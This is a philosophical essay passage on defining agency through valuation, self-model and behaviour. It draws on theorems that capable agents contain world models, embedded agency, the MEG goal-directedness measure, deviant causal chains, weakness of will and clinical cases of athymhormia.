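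The theorem also shows only that an observer can interpret the agent as having a model, and this interpretation depends on how the observer chooses the agent's boundary, the good states and the set K. Even when an agent regulates itself, as an animal does with its body temperature, the theorem attributes to it a model of its environment and never a self-model.

### When an inner state represents the system

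A constitutive definition needs a stricter test of whether an inner state is part of a self-model. Three conditions seem reasonable: the system uses the state in choosing what to do, the state can be wrong, and changing it changes behaviour in a way that fits what it represents.

The vacuum cleaner's battery reading meets all three conditions. It affects the choice of route. It can be wrong, since a faulty gauge may show 80% when the battery is nearly flat. If an engineer changes the stored number from 80% to 5% without touching the battery, the machine returns to its dock. The change in behaviour must fit the content of the reading, as it does here. Smashing the memory chip would also change the machine's behaviour, but that wouldn't show that the chip had represented the battery. The battery's actual charge affects behaviour too, because the wheels slow down as it drains, but the charge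 doesn't represent anything because it can't be wrong about itself.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use a similar test. They alter a network's internal representation of a game board, for example, and check whether its moves change as if the board itself had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can become circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to such changes nearly amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. It seems researchers can avoid the circularity by testing whether the network adapts without assuming that it will, since it may fail.

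### What capable agents must model

We can infer more about an agent that performs well in many different situations than about a doorstop, which does only one thing. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a score. Experimenters intervene on the environment by fixing a variable or hiding some of the agent's observations, and the agent knows which intervention is in force. Its regret is the difference between its expected score and the best possible one. In almost all decision problems of this kind, if the regret stays below δ for a large family of interventions, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and it is zero if the agent always decides optimally.

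Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose treatment A helps only patients with a certain hidden condition and B only patients without it. Experimenters gradually raise the probability that the patient has the condition, and the agent switches from B to A at 0.4. If the agent chooses optimally, the treatments are equally good at that point, so 0.4 × a = 0.6 × b, where a and b are their cure rates. The agent is therefore acting as if a were 1.5 times b. The full proof repeats this procedure until it has recovered the whole causal structure. The intuition, according to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, is that an agent can keep its score high through all these disturbances only if it takes into account the causes of the score, the causes of those causes, and so on.

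Richens and colleagues prove a companion theorem for agents whose goals take several steps. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Suppose that for every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

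√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof extracts P by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts, and a robot must commit in advance to the door opening either at most k times in 50 attempts or more than k times. A competent robot picks "more than k" when k is small and switches when k is about 15, which is 30% of 50. The formula implies that an agent only half as successful as the best possible one must still reflect this probability to within about 0.09 if n is 101, and about 0.009 if n is 10,001.

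The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal and still carry no information about these probabilities. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered fairly accurate models even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

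Later papers relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent performs well on average. In the original theorems, we read off the model by giving the agent different goals or telling it which intervention is in force. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that gets no such label and observes only its own history, so any model it has must be in its memory.

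None of this shows that capable agents have self-models. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not change the environment, as when a forecaster predicts rain, so the agent does not have to model its decision as a cause. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, drop this assumption, so their result covers a factory robot that moves around and transforms products. But the robot can model the effects of its actions without modelling what makes it choose them. Similarly, the probabilities in the theorem of Richens and colleagues describe what would happen if the agent opened the door, but not whether it will.

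A world-model can still include some facts about the agent. Nayebi proves that an agent with low regret must remember the difference between two situations if the tasks reward opposite bets in them. Suppose a robot must bet on whether it will reach the far room, and the outcome depends on a battery level it can't directly observe. To bet well, it must keep some record of how much charge it has used. Nayebi stresses that the tasks determine what the agent must represent, so a self-model is necessary only to the extent that those tasks depend on facts about the agent.

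The theorems also establish less than the definition requires. Under the definition, M must be a representation that the system uses in choosing. Richens and colleagues say that a world-model is encoded in the agent's policy, but that they have not shown how the agent uses it.

### A world that contains the agent

In most of these theorems, the agent is outside the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses two characters to illustrate what this leaves out. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, affects it only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold all of it in his head. Emmy plays "real life", in an environment that contains her. She has no controller, she is smaller than her world, and her thinking takes place inside it.

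An exact model of Emmy's world would have to describe Emmy exactly, including the model in her head. If her memory holds a billion bits, a complete description of the world must specify those billion bits and everything else, so it will not fit in her memory. A program can contain a full copy of its own source code, but the code doesn't specify everything the running program holds in memory at a given moment.

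This affects the definition of valuation because a world-state includes the system itself, so no system inside the world can apply V to a whole world-state. It has to evaluate a simplified description that includes a simplified version of itself.

Even a small self-model causes trouble if it changes what it represents. *Embedded Agency* compares this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong. Knowing one's own decision can also make it hard to evaluate the alternatives. Suppose that an agent can take either $5 or $10, cares only about money, and is certain that it will take the $10. To work out what taking the $5 would bring, it might calculate

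P($5 gained | takes $5) = P($5 gained and takes $5) / P(takes $5).

Both numbers on the right are 0, so the result is undefined.

An agent that reasons by proof can take $5 when it could have taken $10. Suppose it searches for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", and takes the $5 if it finds one. If there is a proof, the agent takes the $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. The logician Martin Löb proved that a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

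People easily take the $10, and nobody has fully explained why. One remedy is for the agent to take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, so that it can never be both certain and right about its own choice.

### Predicting oneself

The same idea leads to a general limit on prediction, by what logicians call a diagonal argument:

1. Suppose that a procedure P takes the text of any program that prints 0 or 1, and predicts which it will print.
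2. Write a program D that obtains its own text, runs P on it, and prints the opposite of P's prediction.
3. If P predicts 1, D prints 0. If P predicts 0, D prints 1.
4. So P is wrong about D. If P never reaches an answer, D waits for ever and P has made no prediction.

The argument works however capable P is. It also applies to a system's model of its own policy, if the system consults that model and does the opposite of what it predicts. *Embedded Agency* describes a related problem for two agents that each simulate the other to predict what it will do. Neither simulation finishes, because each contains the other.

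A program can be completely determined and still defy any prediction made by a procedure it consults. D can do this to P, but D is a simple deterministic program, and a different procedure can predict it perfectly by running P and reversing the answer, as long as it keeps its prediction from D. D may look free because it can defy P, but we could build a lamp that switches off when a sign says "on" and on when the sign says "off", and nobody would say the lamp has free will.

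D doesn't control its output either. Anyone who can choose what P tells it can make it print either number, as easily as they could steer a program that always obeys. The argument also doesn't show that people can't predict themselves. The woman who puts her alarm out of reach correctly predicts what she would otherwise do and uses the prediction to change the situation. A prediction can also be correct because the person acts on it, as when someone expects to keep a promise and keeps it.

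### Metzinger's transparent self-model

In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that the brain builds a self-model, a unified model of the whole organism that includes its body, feelings and thoughts. He calls this model "transparent" because we are aware of what it represents but not of the processes that produce it, much as we see a garden through a clean window without seeing the glass. So we don't experience it as a model, and each of us seems to be the person it represents.

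Lucid dreams show what it would mean to lose this transparency. An ordinary dreamer takes the dream world to be real, but a lucid dreamer knows that her mind is producing it. The rubber-hand illusion shows that a self-model can be wrong. An experimenter hides a volunteer's hand, puts a rubber hand in view, and strokes both at the same time. Many volunteers come to feel the touch in the rubber hand and misjudge where their real hand is.

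Metzinger concludes that there are no selves, only self-models that the systems containing them don't recognise as models. His account of transparency seems more secure than this conclusion. We could accept the account and still identify the self with the whole organism, which certainly exists and has some mistaken beliefs about itself. The three-part definition doesn't depend on whether selves exist, because a system's "own" states are states of the whole system.

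The definition doesn't require transparency either. The self-improving AI agent described above keeps its self-model as an explicit record, and its designers don't trust an entry just because the language model generated it. The agent could satisfy the requirement for M while treating M as a record that may be wrong. On Metzinger's account, a system that recognised its entire self-model as a model would have no sense of being someone.

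### Does robust agency require a self?

One reason to think that robust agents need a self-model is that they may face adversaries. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that an agent must monitor itself, because otherwise an opponent could defeat every plan and the agent would keep making new ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock will lose to anyone who spots the habit, unless she notices it first. Another reason is that agents may have limited time. A ship's navigator whose calculations take two hours needs to know that before relying on them to avoid a reef an hour away.

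These examples support particular pieces of self-knowledge: a record of failures and estimates of one's habits and speed. They don't show that the pieces must form a single model. A program whose self-model is just a counter can avoid endless replanning by changing its strategy after three failed plans.

A more ambitious argument is that a system that never stops learning needs a self. If every new lesson can change how the system behaves, something has to stay fixed or its behaviour will become incoherent. On this argument, the fixed part is the self. But a system can stay the same without representing itself. A cell keeps itself distinct from its surroundings by maintaining a membrane, whether or not anything in the cell represents the membrane. The argument therefore supports self-maintenance or stable values more than it supports M.

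In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti deny that agency in general requires a self-model. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings to guide later interactions. An agent refers to itself only at a higher level, by storing patterns from its own past activity and giving them different weights when new input arrives. But their threshold for agency is so low that four electrons might meet it, so their account helps little in deciding what robust agency requires.

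Nayebi's point about tasks seems a better guide. An agent needs to represent the facts about itself that affect how well its actions work, and more of these facts matter in a harsh or changeable environment. Where few matter, a system can perform perfectly with almost no self-model, and it will barely be an agent under the three-part definition. For example, a program that never loses at noughts and crosses needs to keep track of little about itself beyond which symbol is its own.

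## Joining valence, self-model and behaviour in one definition

A valuation and a self-model do not make a system an agent if neither affects what it does. A robot vacuum cleaner could store a score for every room and an accurate reading of its own battery level, and still drive around at random. The definition therefore has to state how the valuation, the self-model and behaviour are connected.

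### The formal definition

Let h be the system's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, and let π(a | h) be the probability that its policy gives to action a after that history. The world-model and the self-model M together yield P(s | h, a), the probability that the system assigns to state s if it takes action a. Here s is a simplified description of a world-state, and V(s) is the value that the system gives it. The predicted value of an action is then

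Q(h, a) = Σ P(s | h, a) V(s),

where the sum runs over all the descriptions s. A system is an agent to the extent that:

1. it has a self-model M, and its predictions P depend on M;
2. it has a valuation V, with a zero that separates good states from bad ones;
3. it tends to take actions with higher Q, and it does so because their Q is higher.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner can clean the far room or return to its dock. Finishing the room is worth +5, getting stranded with a flat battery −10, and sitting in the dock 0. When its battery reading is 80%, it predicts a 95% chance of finishing, so cleaning the far room has a Q of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × (−10) = 4.25, and it goes there. When the reading is 20%, it predicts a 20% chance of finishing, so Q falls to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7, and it docks. Only M differs between the two cases, since the house and the valuation are the same.

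If a faulty gauge leads the machine to strand itself, its behaviour still follows its valuation, because Q depends on what the system predicts, not on what happens. A system also does not have to calculate the sum. Someone who imagines two ways of spending the evening and picks the more appealing one has a rough version of Q, which is enough if the ranking depends on her models and her valuation.

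The third condition depends only on how Q ranks the actions, so something else in the system has to fix the zero of V.

Each part of the definition involves a yes-or-no question and at least one question of degree.

| Part | Yes or no | Matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Self-model | Do the system's predictions depend on a representation of itself? | How much of the system it covers, and how accurately |
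| Valuation | Does a zero separate good states from bad ones? | How many different states it tells apart |
| Behaviour | Would a different ranking of the options change what the system does? | How reliably, how quickly and in how many situations |

A system with a "no" in any row is not an agent. Among systems with three yeses, the degrees do not combine into a single scale. In a forum post on agency and causation, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list eight dimensions of agency, including how many options a system has, how much its actions influence, and how consistently it pursues one goal. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. But the Go-playing program AlphaGo pursues its goal more consistently than a human and has far fewer options, so it is unclear which is more of an agent.

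### Fit and prediction

"Behaviour follows valence" can mean that behaviour fits V, that V predicts behaviour, or that V causes behaviour. Behaviour fits V if the system always does what V ranks highest. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour fits a desire to stop the water, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would not adapt. Fit is also too easy to find, because for any behaviour we can invent a V that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Yet it is too strict for real agents, because their behaviour no longer fits V after a single clumsy move.

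Prediction allows for mistakes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number by measuring how much a supposed goal helps us predict a system. They call the measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can smell which, and goes either towards the cheese or away from it. The calculation has four steps:

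1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every possible rate of success, find the policy that achieves this rate and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies describe cheese-seekers of every level of competence, without assuming anything else about them.
3. Pick the policy from step 2 that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

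In symbols,

MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ],

where D is a decision, n is the number of options, q is one of the policies from step 2, and E averages over the mouse's actual behaviour.

Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p. The policies in step 2 go towards it with probability r, for every r from 0 to 1, and the best predictor is the one with r = p. With logarithms to base 2, the formula becomes

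MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

For p = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that does so half the time scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they give 0.19 (0.28 bits) for p = 0.8 and 0.69 (1 bit) for p = 1.

The bits measure evidence. If the mouse goes towards the cheese in 18 of 20 trials, its choices are about 1,570 times as likely if it seeks cheese with 90% reliability as if it moves at random. A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because knowing where the cheese is does not help to predict which way the mouse will turn.

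Evidence that a system has a goal differs from the strength of the goal's influence. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on an agent that crosses a windy grid to reach a goal beside a cliff. The agent's policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 18.9 when it was four. The policy was optimal for its goal in both cases, but many more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing that goal.

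MEG also doesn't distinguish good from bad. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit for the utility function that rewards getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. We could then tell whether the mouse prefers to get the cheese or avoid it, but not whether cheese is good for it or merely less bad than the alternative.

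Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure does not separate having a goal from being able to reach it. In a grid without cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so a mouse that is desperate for cheese and one that is indifferent both score 0. MacDermott and colleagues could reply that behaviour in that grid gives no evidence about the mouse's goal, but the objection still shows that a low score need not mean a weak goal.

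The three-part definition avoids some of this confusion because Q uses the system's own predictions. For example, a mouse with a reversed sense of smell might always run away from the cheese while expecting to find it. With the negative sign added, the mouse scores −1 bit based on where the cheese is and +1 bit based on where it expects the cheese to be. The second score is the one that matters for agency, but we need to know what the mouse predicts to calculate it.

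### Causation

A valuation can predict behaviour without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Larry who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but that is not why he goes. Either desire would make sense of the trip and would have led us to predict it. Davidson argued that we can explain the difference only by saying that the desire for a haircut caused the trip. Some philosophers reject this causal explanation and appeal instead to what Larry would have done in other circumstances. He would have gone if Gus had run out of soda, but not if Gus had stopped cutting hair.

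Kenton and colleagues use the same kind of counterfactual to define agents, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is also a mouse, which chooses between two squares on icy ground. It ends up on the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse's chance of getting it is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped three times out of four, these chances would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the new ice should choose left in order to end up on the right.

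Further experiments can identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenters give the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, it should stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If its choices stop affecting anything, it should stop adjusting altogether. A variable that kept changing even then would be responding to something other than the results of the choice. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly finds every decision and goal, relative to the variables that the experimenters include, if agents learn about each change and always respond optimally.

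This test addresses a weakness of MEG, which depends only on the situations a system actually encounters. The robot that learned to run to the right-hand end of its course, where the coin always lay, would score well both for reaching the coin and for reaching the end until someone moved the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues may distinguish true goals from such coincidences.

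### The rewired thermostat

Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a thermostat whose heater now cools the room, much like the thermostat Levine wires to an air conditioner. Suppose the target is 20 °C and the thermostat signals "on" below that temperature and "off" above it.

1. The room is at 18 °C, so the thermostat signals "on". The heater would have warmed the room, but the air conditioner cools it to 17 °C.
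2. Since 17 °C is also below the target, the signal stays on, and the room gets colder until the air conditioner can cool it no further.
3. If the room starts at 22 °C instead, the thermostat signals "off", although "on" would now bring the temperature down to the target.
4. An agent that valued 20 °C and noticed what was happening would reverse the rule. The thermostat keeps the old one, so it fails the test.

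The thermostat receives evidence of the change, since the temperature falls whenever it signals "on". But it has no mechanism for using this evidence to revise a prediction about what "on" will do.

MEG would not detect the failure. If we score the thermostat by how close it brings the room to 20 °C, it always picks the better of its two signals before the rewiring and always the worse one afterwards, so its MEG is 1 bit both times. With the negative sign added, the score drops from +1 to −1, as if the thermostat had started working against its goal, although its rule is the same.

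Turning the dial to 23 °C changes the thermostat's behaviour, much as a change in V should, so the dial setting is arguably a valuation that causes behaviour. But it does not act through Q, because the thermostat predicts nothing. To satisfy the third condition, a system must respond in the right way to changes both in its valuation and in the effects of its actions.

Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the air conditioner, so they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting when training ends. They regard this as an insight into how simple agents get their goals. Under the three-part definition, the larger system qualifies because it includes people with models and valuations of their own, which does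 not make the thermostat itself any more of an agent.

A trained system with a fixed policy can still respond to new information, because its input is the whole history, which may include evidence that something has changed. If told in its prompt that two buttons have swapped functions, a language model with fixed weights might press the other one. It therefore seems better to test what the system does after receiving the evidence than to look for a change in its policy.

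### Deviant causal chains

Davidson's climber is a problem for all three readings. He wishes to be rid of the man on his rope, and the wish unnerves him so much that he lets go. His letting go fits his valuation, an observer who knew him well might have predicted it, and his wish causes it, but he does not let go on purpose. Philosophers call such a case a deviant causal chain, because the mental states that could explain an intentional action cause the movement in a way that does not make it intentional.

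The climber may even pass a simple version of the causal test. Suppose a safety latch connects the rope to his hips, so that loosening his hands would achieve nothing. If he learns this early enough, the terrible thought never occurs to him and his hands stay firm, so his behaviour changes with the effects of his actions, as an agent's would. If he learns it only once his hands are already slipping, he will not tighten his grip, which is why some philosophers hold that his movement is not sensitive enough to count as an action.

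A stricter test reverses the effect of the movement, as with the thermostat. If a device dropped the other man when the climber tightened his grip, a climber who had chosen to be rid of him would grip harder, but the unnerved climber's hands would still loosen, because fear loosens them.

The repair is to require that the valuation work through the self-model and a choice. The climber's self-model must represent letting go as something he can do, his models must predict the result, V must rank that result above the alternatives, and the ranking must select the movement. "Choice" means only this last step, in which the system would have done something else if something else had ranked higher. The actual climber's wish leads to a thought that frightens him, and the fear makes his hands slip without any ranking selecting the movement.

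Deviance can return at a later step. Suppose the climber does choose to let go, but his decision horrifies him so much that his hands slip before he can carry it out. One remedy is to require, as Harry Frankfurt did, that the process guide the movement while it happens. This seems better than requiring the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement, since nerves and muscles always come in between. The self-model can help here, because a climber who lets go deliberately expects to feel his fingers open and will free one if it catches.

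McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, argues that such chains violate a general constraint on causation, roughly that a cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. For the climber, this might mean that any sufficiently awful thought would have loosened his hands, so his particular wish is too specific to count as the cause. Davidson himself doubted that anyone could fully analyse action in causal terms, and someone may yet find a deviant chain that the repair does not rule out.

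Some deviant causal chains begin with a real action. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man is clearly an agent, and he fired on purpose. The definition can also explain why he did not kill on purpose, since his models had not predicted, when he chose to shoot, that his enemy would die in this way.

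### Weakness of will

People also act against their own valuations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) discusses Michael Bratman's example of Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he needs to be up early with a clear head. He tells a friend that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but that he is drinking anyway. Sam is obviously acting, and he might well go and find another bottle if this one ran out, so a definition that required agents to do whatever they value most would wrongly exclude him.

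R. M. Hare denied that such cases exist. He held that anyone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something does it if he can, so Sam either cannot stop or does not really think that he should. J. L. Austin says that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". In his counterexample, dessert at a dinner is served in one portion per guest, and he takes two without snatching at them or losing control of himself.

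Davidson accepted that weakness of will happens, but he was also attracted to two principles that seem to rule it out. The first is that people who believe they are free to do either of two things will do the one they want more, if they intentionally do either. The second is that people want more strongly whatever they judge to be better. He resolved the conflict by distinguishing the judgement that all the reasons favour abstaining from the conclusion that abstaining is better. Similarly, Hercule Poirot may think that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty. In Davidson's view, the weak-willed person never draws the conclusion. But Sam seems to be still drinking after having drawn it.

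Three replies could defend the formal definition. The first is that agency comes in degrees, so an agent only has to tend towards what it values. Someone who keeps a resolution not to drink on nine evenings out of ten scores about 0.53 bits per evening, so an occasional lapse does little harm. However, someone who keeps it on only half of the evenings scores 0, though they act just as much as anyone else. This reply also treats lapses as random errors, but Sam's drinking is not random.

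Another reply is that behaviour has to follow V only under normal conditions, just as a clock with a frozen mechanism is still a clock. This might account for Sam, who is depressed, but nothing was wrong with Austin. "Normal" is also hard to define. If it means the conditions under which people do what they value most, the requirement is empty. If it means the usual conditions, weakness of will is probably too common to count as abnormal.

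The third reply is that Sam has more than one valuation. Suppose he judges the relief of drinking to be worth 3 and a clear head tomorrow to be worth 5. The valuation that controls his behaviour might halve the value of anything that must wait until morning, so the clear head counts for only 2.5 and he drinks. This is close to Alfred Mele's view that the strength of a desire may not match how the person evaluates its object, for example because the reward is near. Sam's behaviour then follows a valuation, but not the one he would defend to his friend.

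Competing valuations explain the most, but they could fit any behaviour if we can add a new valuation whenever someone does something unexpected. Each valuation therefore needs its own evidence. For example, cancelling Sam's early start should make abstaining less attractive without changing the attraction of the wine. Swapping the wine for grape juice should instead make the bottle less attractive.

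A person's considered judgement may not be the best guide to what she values. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always judged that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. But her talents lie elsewhere, she grows restless and sad, and one day she leaves on impulse. Arpaly argues that Emily acts rationally, because leaving fits her beliefs and desires as a whole better than staying. If valence includes her restlessness and sadness, leaving may also follow her valuation more closely than her judgement did.

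The third condition, revised to handle the climber and Sam, is that the system has at least one valuation V for which it tends to choose actions with higher Q because its models and V rank them higher, and that this ranking guides the action until it is finished. Sam meets the condition through the valuation that favours wine. So does an addict who hates his craving, since the condition does not specify which of a system's valuations ought to guide its actions.

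## Cases that test whether each part is needed

One way to test whether a definition of agency needs a given part is to find a system that lacks only that part and ask whether it is still an agent. Real systems seldom lack exactly one part, so philosophers also invent cases.

### Agents that feel nothing good or bad

The definition leaves open whether an agent has to feel anything. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings who perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. A philosophical Vulcan would not eat a good meal for enjoyment, but she might still want to advance science or help the people around her because she thinks these things are important.

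Chalmers is mainly interested in whether Vulcans matter morally, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. But his case relies on the claim that a being can have goals without feelings. Kant seems to have doubted this. He wrote that rational beings with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure would know all objects "without being moved by them". Some recent philosophers, including Galen Strawson and Declan Smithies, hold that a desire requires pleasure or satisfaction in getting what one wants, or perhaps in expecting to get it, which would mean that Vulcans have no desires.

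Chalmers replies that Vulcans have states that work just like desires. They believe that a goal is worth pursuing, and they act when they think doing so will achieve it. People do many dull things that bring them no pleasure. He also appeals to the separation of wanting from liking, but this gives his reply only limited support, because an animal that wants something without liking it can still like other things, whereas a Vulcan can't like anything.

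Smithies also argues that without feeling there is no good reason to act. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios, not because he wants to hear the news or enjoys the music. Chalmers thinks this man does want to turn on radios, and that Vulcans are in a better position because they act for ends they judge important. Under the three-part definition, the man's case depends on how his disposition works. If he reaches for the same knob whatever he expects it to do, he resembles a thermostat. If he would reach for a different knob after learning that someone had rewired the radio, he may be following a valuation, though a strange one.

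Vulcans pose a harder problem for the requirement that a valuation have a zero. A Vulcan scientist could have a zero if she judged a new vaccine to be good, a lost data set to be bad, and the colour of the laboratory walls to be neither. If she could only say which of two outcomes was more important, she would have a utility function but no valuation. The definition would then not count her as an agent, even if she planned and carried out the same research, which seems wrong. The zero may matter more to whether things go well or badly for her than to whether she acts.

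The effect is clearer when motivation is removed as well as feeling. Chalmers describes a "pure thinker", which has rich thoughts about mathematics but no sensations, feelings or motivation to act. He is inclined to say that killing one would be a very serious wrong. But it is not an agent, except perhaps in choosing what to think about. Zombies, in philosophy, are imaginary beings that resemble humans as closely as possible but are not conscious. Chalmers is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that they could have desires of the Vulcan kind, in which case they too would be agents under the definition.

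These beings are all imaginary, and it is hard to know how far to trust our intuitions about them. The nearest real case Chalmers mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness. But she has plenty of positive experiences, so she resembles a Vulcan at most in lacking negative ones.

### People who stop starting things

Brain damage provides a real test, although it takes away something different. Strokes, carbon monoxide or a lack of oxygen can damage both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Some patients then do almost nothing on their own initiative. Neurologists call this athymhormia, auto-activation deficit or loss of psychic self-activation. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) lists its main features as a striking drop in spontaneous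 movement and speech, a feeling of mental emptiness, and flat emotions. A question or request from someone else can temporarily make the patient active again.

Doctors can easily mistake the condition for depression. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* mentions a survey in which fewer than half of British neurologists and psychiatrists thought that disorders of motivation were distinct from depression. But one patient, a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning, showed no sign of sadness, boredom or anxiety. After several small strokes, he would sit silently in front of his doctor until asked a question, then answer briefly and sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about, he said he had been thinking of nothing. He remained like this for more than seven years. Another patient, aged 19, sat on a village bench from morning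 until after sunset because her parents had left her there to rest.

A Vulcan's judgements about what is worth doing motivate her, but the professor's barely motivated him. He did sound a little like a Vulcan when he explained why he still taught occasionally: "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm."

*Disconnecting force from money* compares thirteen patients with athymhormia with thirteen who had Parkinson's disease and were not taking medication. In one task, the experimenters told the patients how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, the patients could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The two groups followed the instructions equally well, and their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, responded to the money in the same way. But the patients with athymhormia did not adjust their grip to the amount they could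 win.

These patients apparently valued the money and could squeeze hard enough to win it, but the valuation did not affect their behaviour. If so, they lacked the third part of the definition. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* gives a compatible explanation, in which the damage stops the basal ganglia from amplifying a signal that the frontal cortex needs to select and start actions. The experiment is limited because skin conductance measures arousal, not valence, and can rise for bad events as well as good ones. The comparison group also had Parkinson's disease, which often causes apathy itself, so it was not a normal baseline.

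*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a 41-year-old man, KD, after strokes in one part of the basal ganglia. KD had lost his job and had not got round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been a keen listener to music, but after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". His IQ was normal, and he did not score as depressed on any of three scales.

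KD watched a light change from red to amber to green, and had to look at a target when it turned green. The reward started at 150 pence and fell quickly. An eye movement 63 milliseconds after green earned about 80 pence, and one after 280 milliseconds earned about 9. People need around 200 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement, so to win the larger sums they had to start preparing during amber and risk a fine of 10 pence for moving too soon. Healthy volunteers often took this gamble, and 42% of their eye movements were early, compared with 8% of KD's. Most of KD's early movements came before the light turned green.

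KD did the task again an hour after taking a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. His early movements rose from 14% at the start of the session to 43% at the end, while volunteers who repeated the task without the drug hardly changed. He later became more motivated and sociable on another drug that acts on dopamine receptors. So the strokes had weakened either his valuation of the money or its influence on what he did. The task cannot distinguish these, and he is only one patient. Levodopa did not help LD, a young man whom Riveros and colleagues followed for three years after a heroin overdose cut off oxygen to his brain. LD's drive largely returned anyway, although his planning and memory remained poor.

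The patients show that someone can know what is worth doing, be able to do it, and still not do it. This supports the requirement that behaviour follow the valuation. They don't show that agency requires feeling, because the damage affects emotion, spontaneous thought and movement together. The intellect can also be impaired. Even the professor, whose memory and general intelligence were intact, failed to find the first rule of a card-sorting test in 50 attempts. He also remained an agent, since he chose his words when he answered his doctor and sometimes gave his classes, but he acted in far fewer situations than before.

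### Losing the sense of self

Some people lose the feeling that they are the one acting, but still act. In depersonalisation, people feel detached from their bodies and seem to watch themselves from a distance. Ciaunica, Ayache and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences*, quote someone who says, "I 'know' I'm in control, but I'm not 'feeling' in control."

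Ciaunica and colleagues compared 46 people who often experienced depersonalisation with 47 who rarely did. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone up to 0.9 seconds later, rated their sense of agency and estimated the delay. People tend to judge the delay between their own action and its effect to be shorter than an equal delay between two sounds, so psychologists use the estimate as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. The two groups did not differ significantly overall on either measure, but agency ratings fell more clearly with longer delays in the group with frequent depersonalisation.

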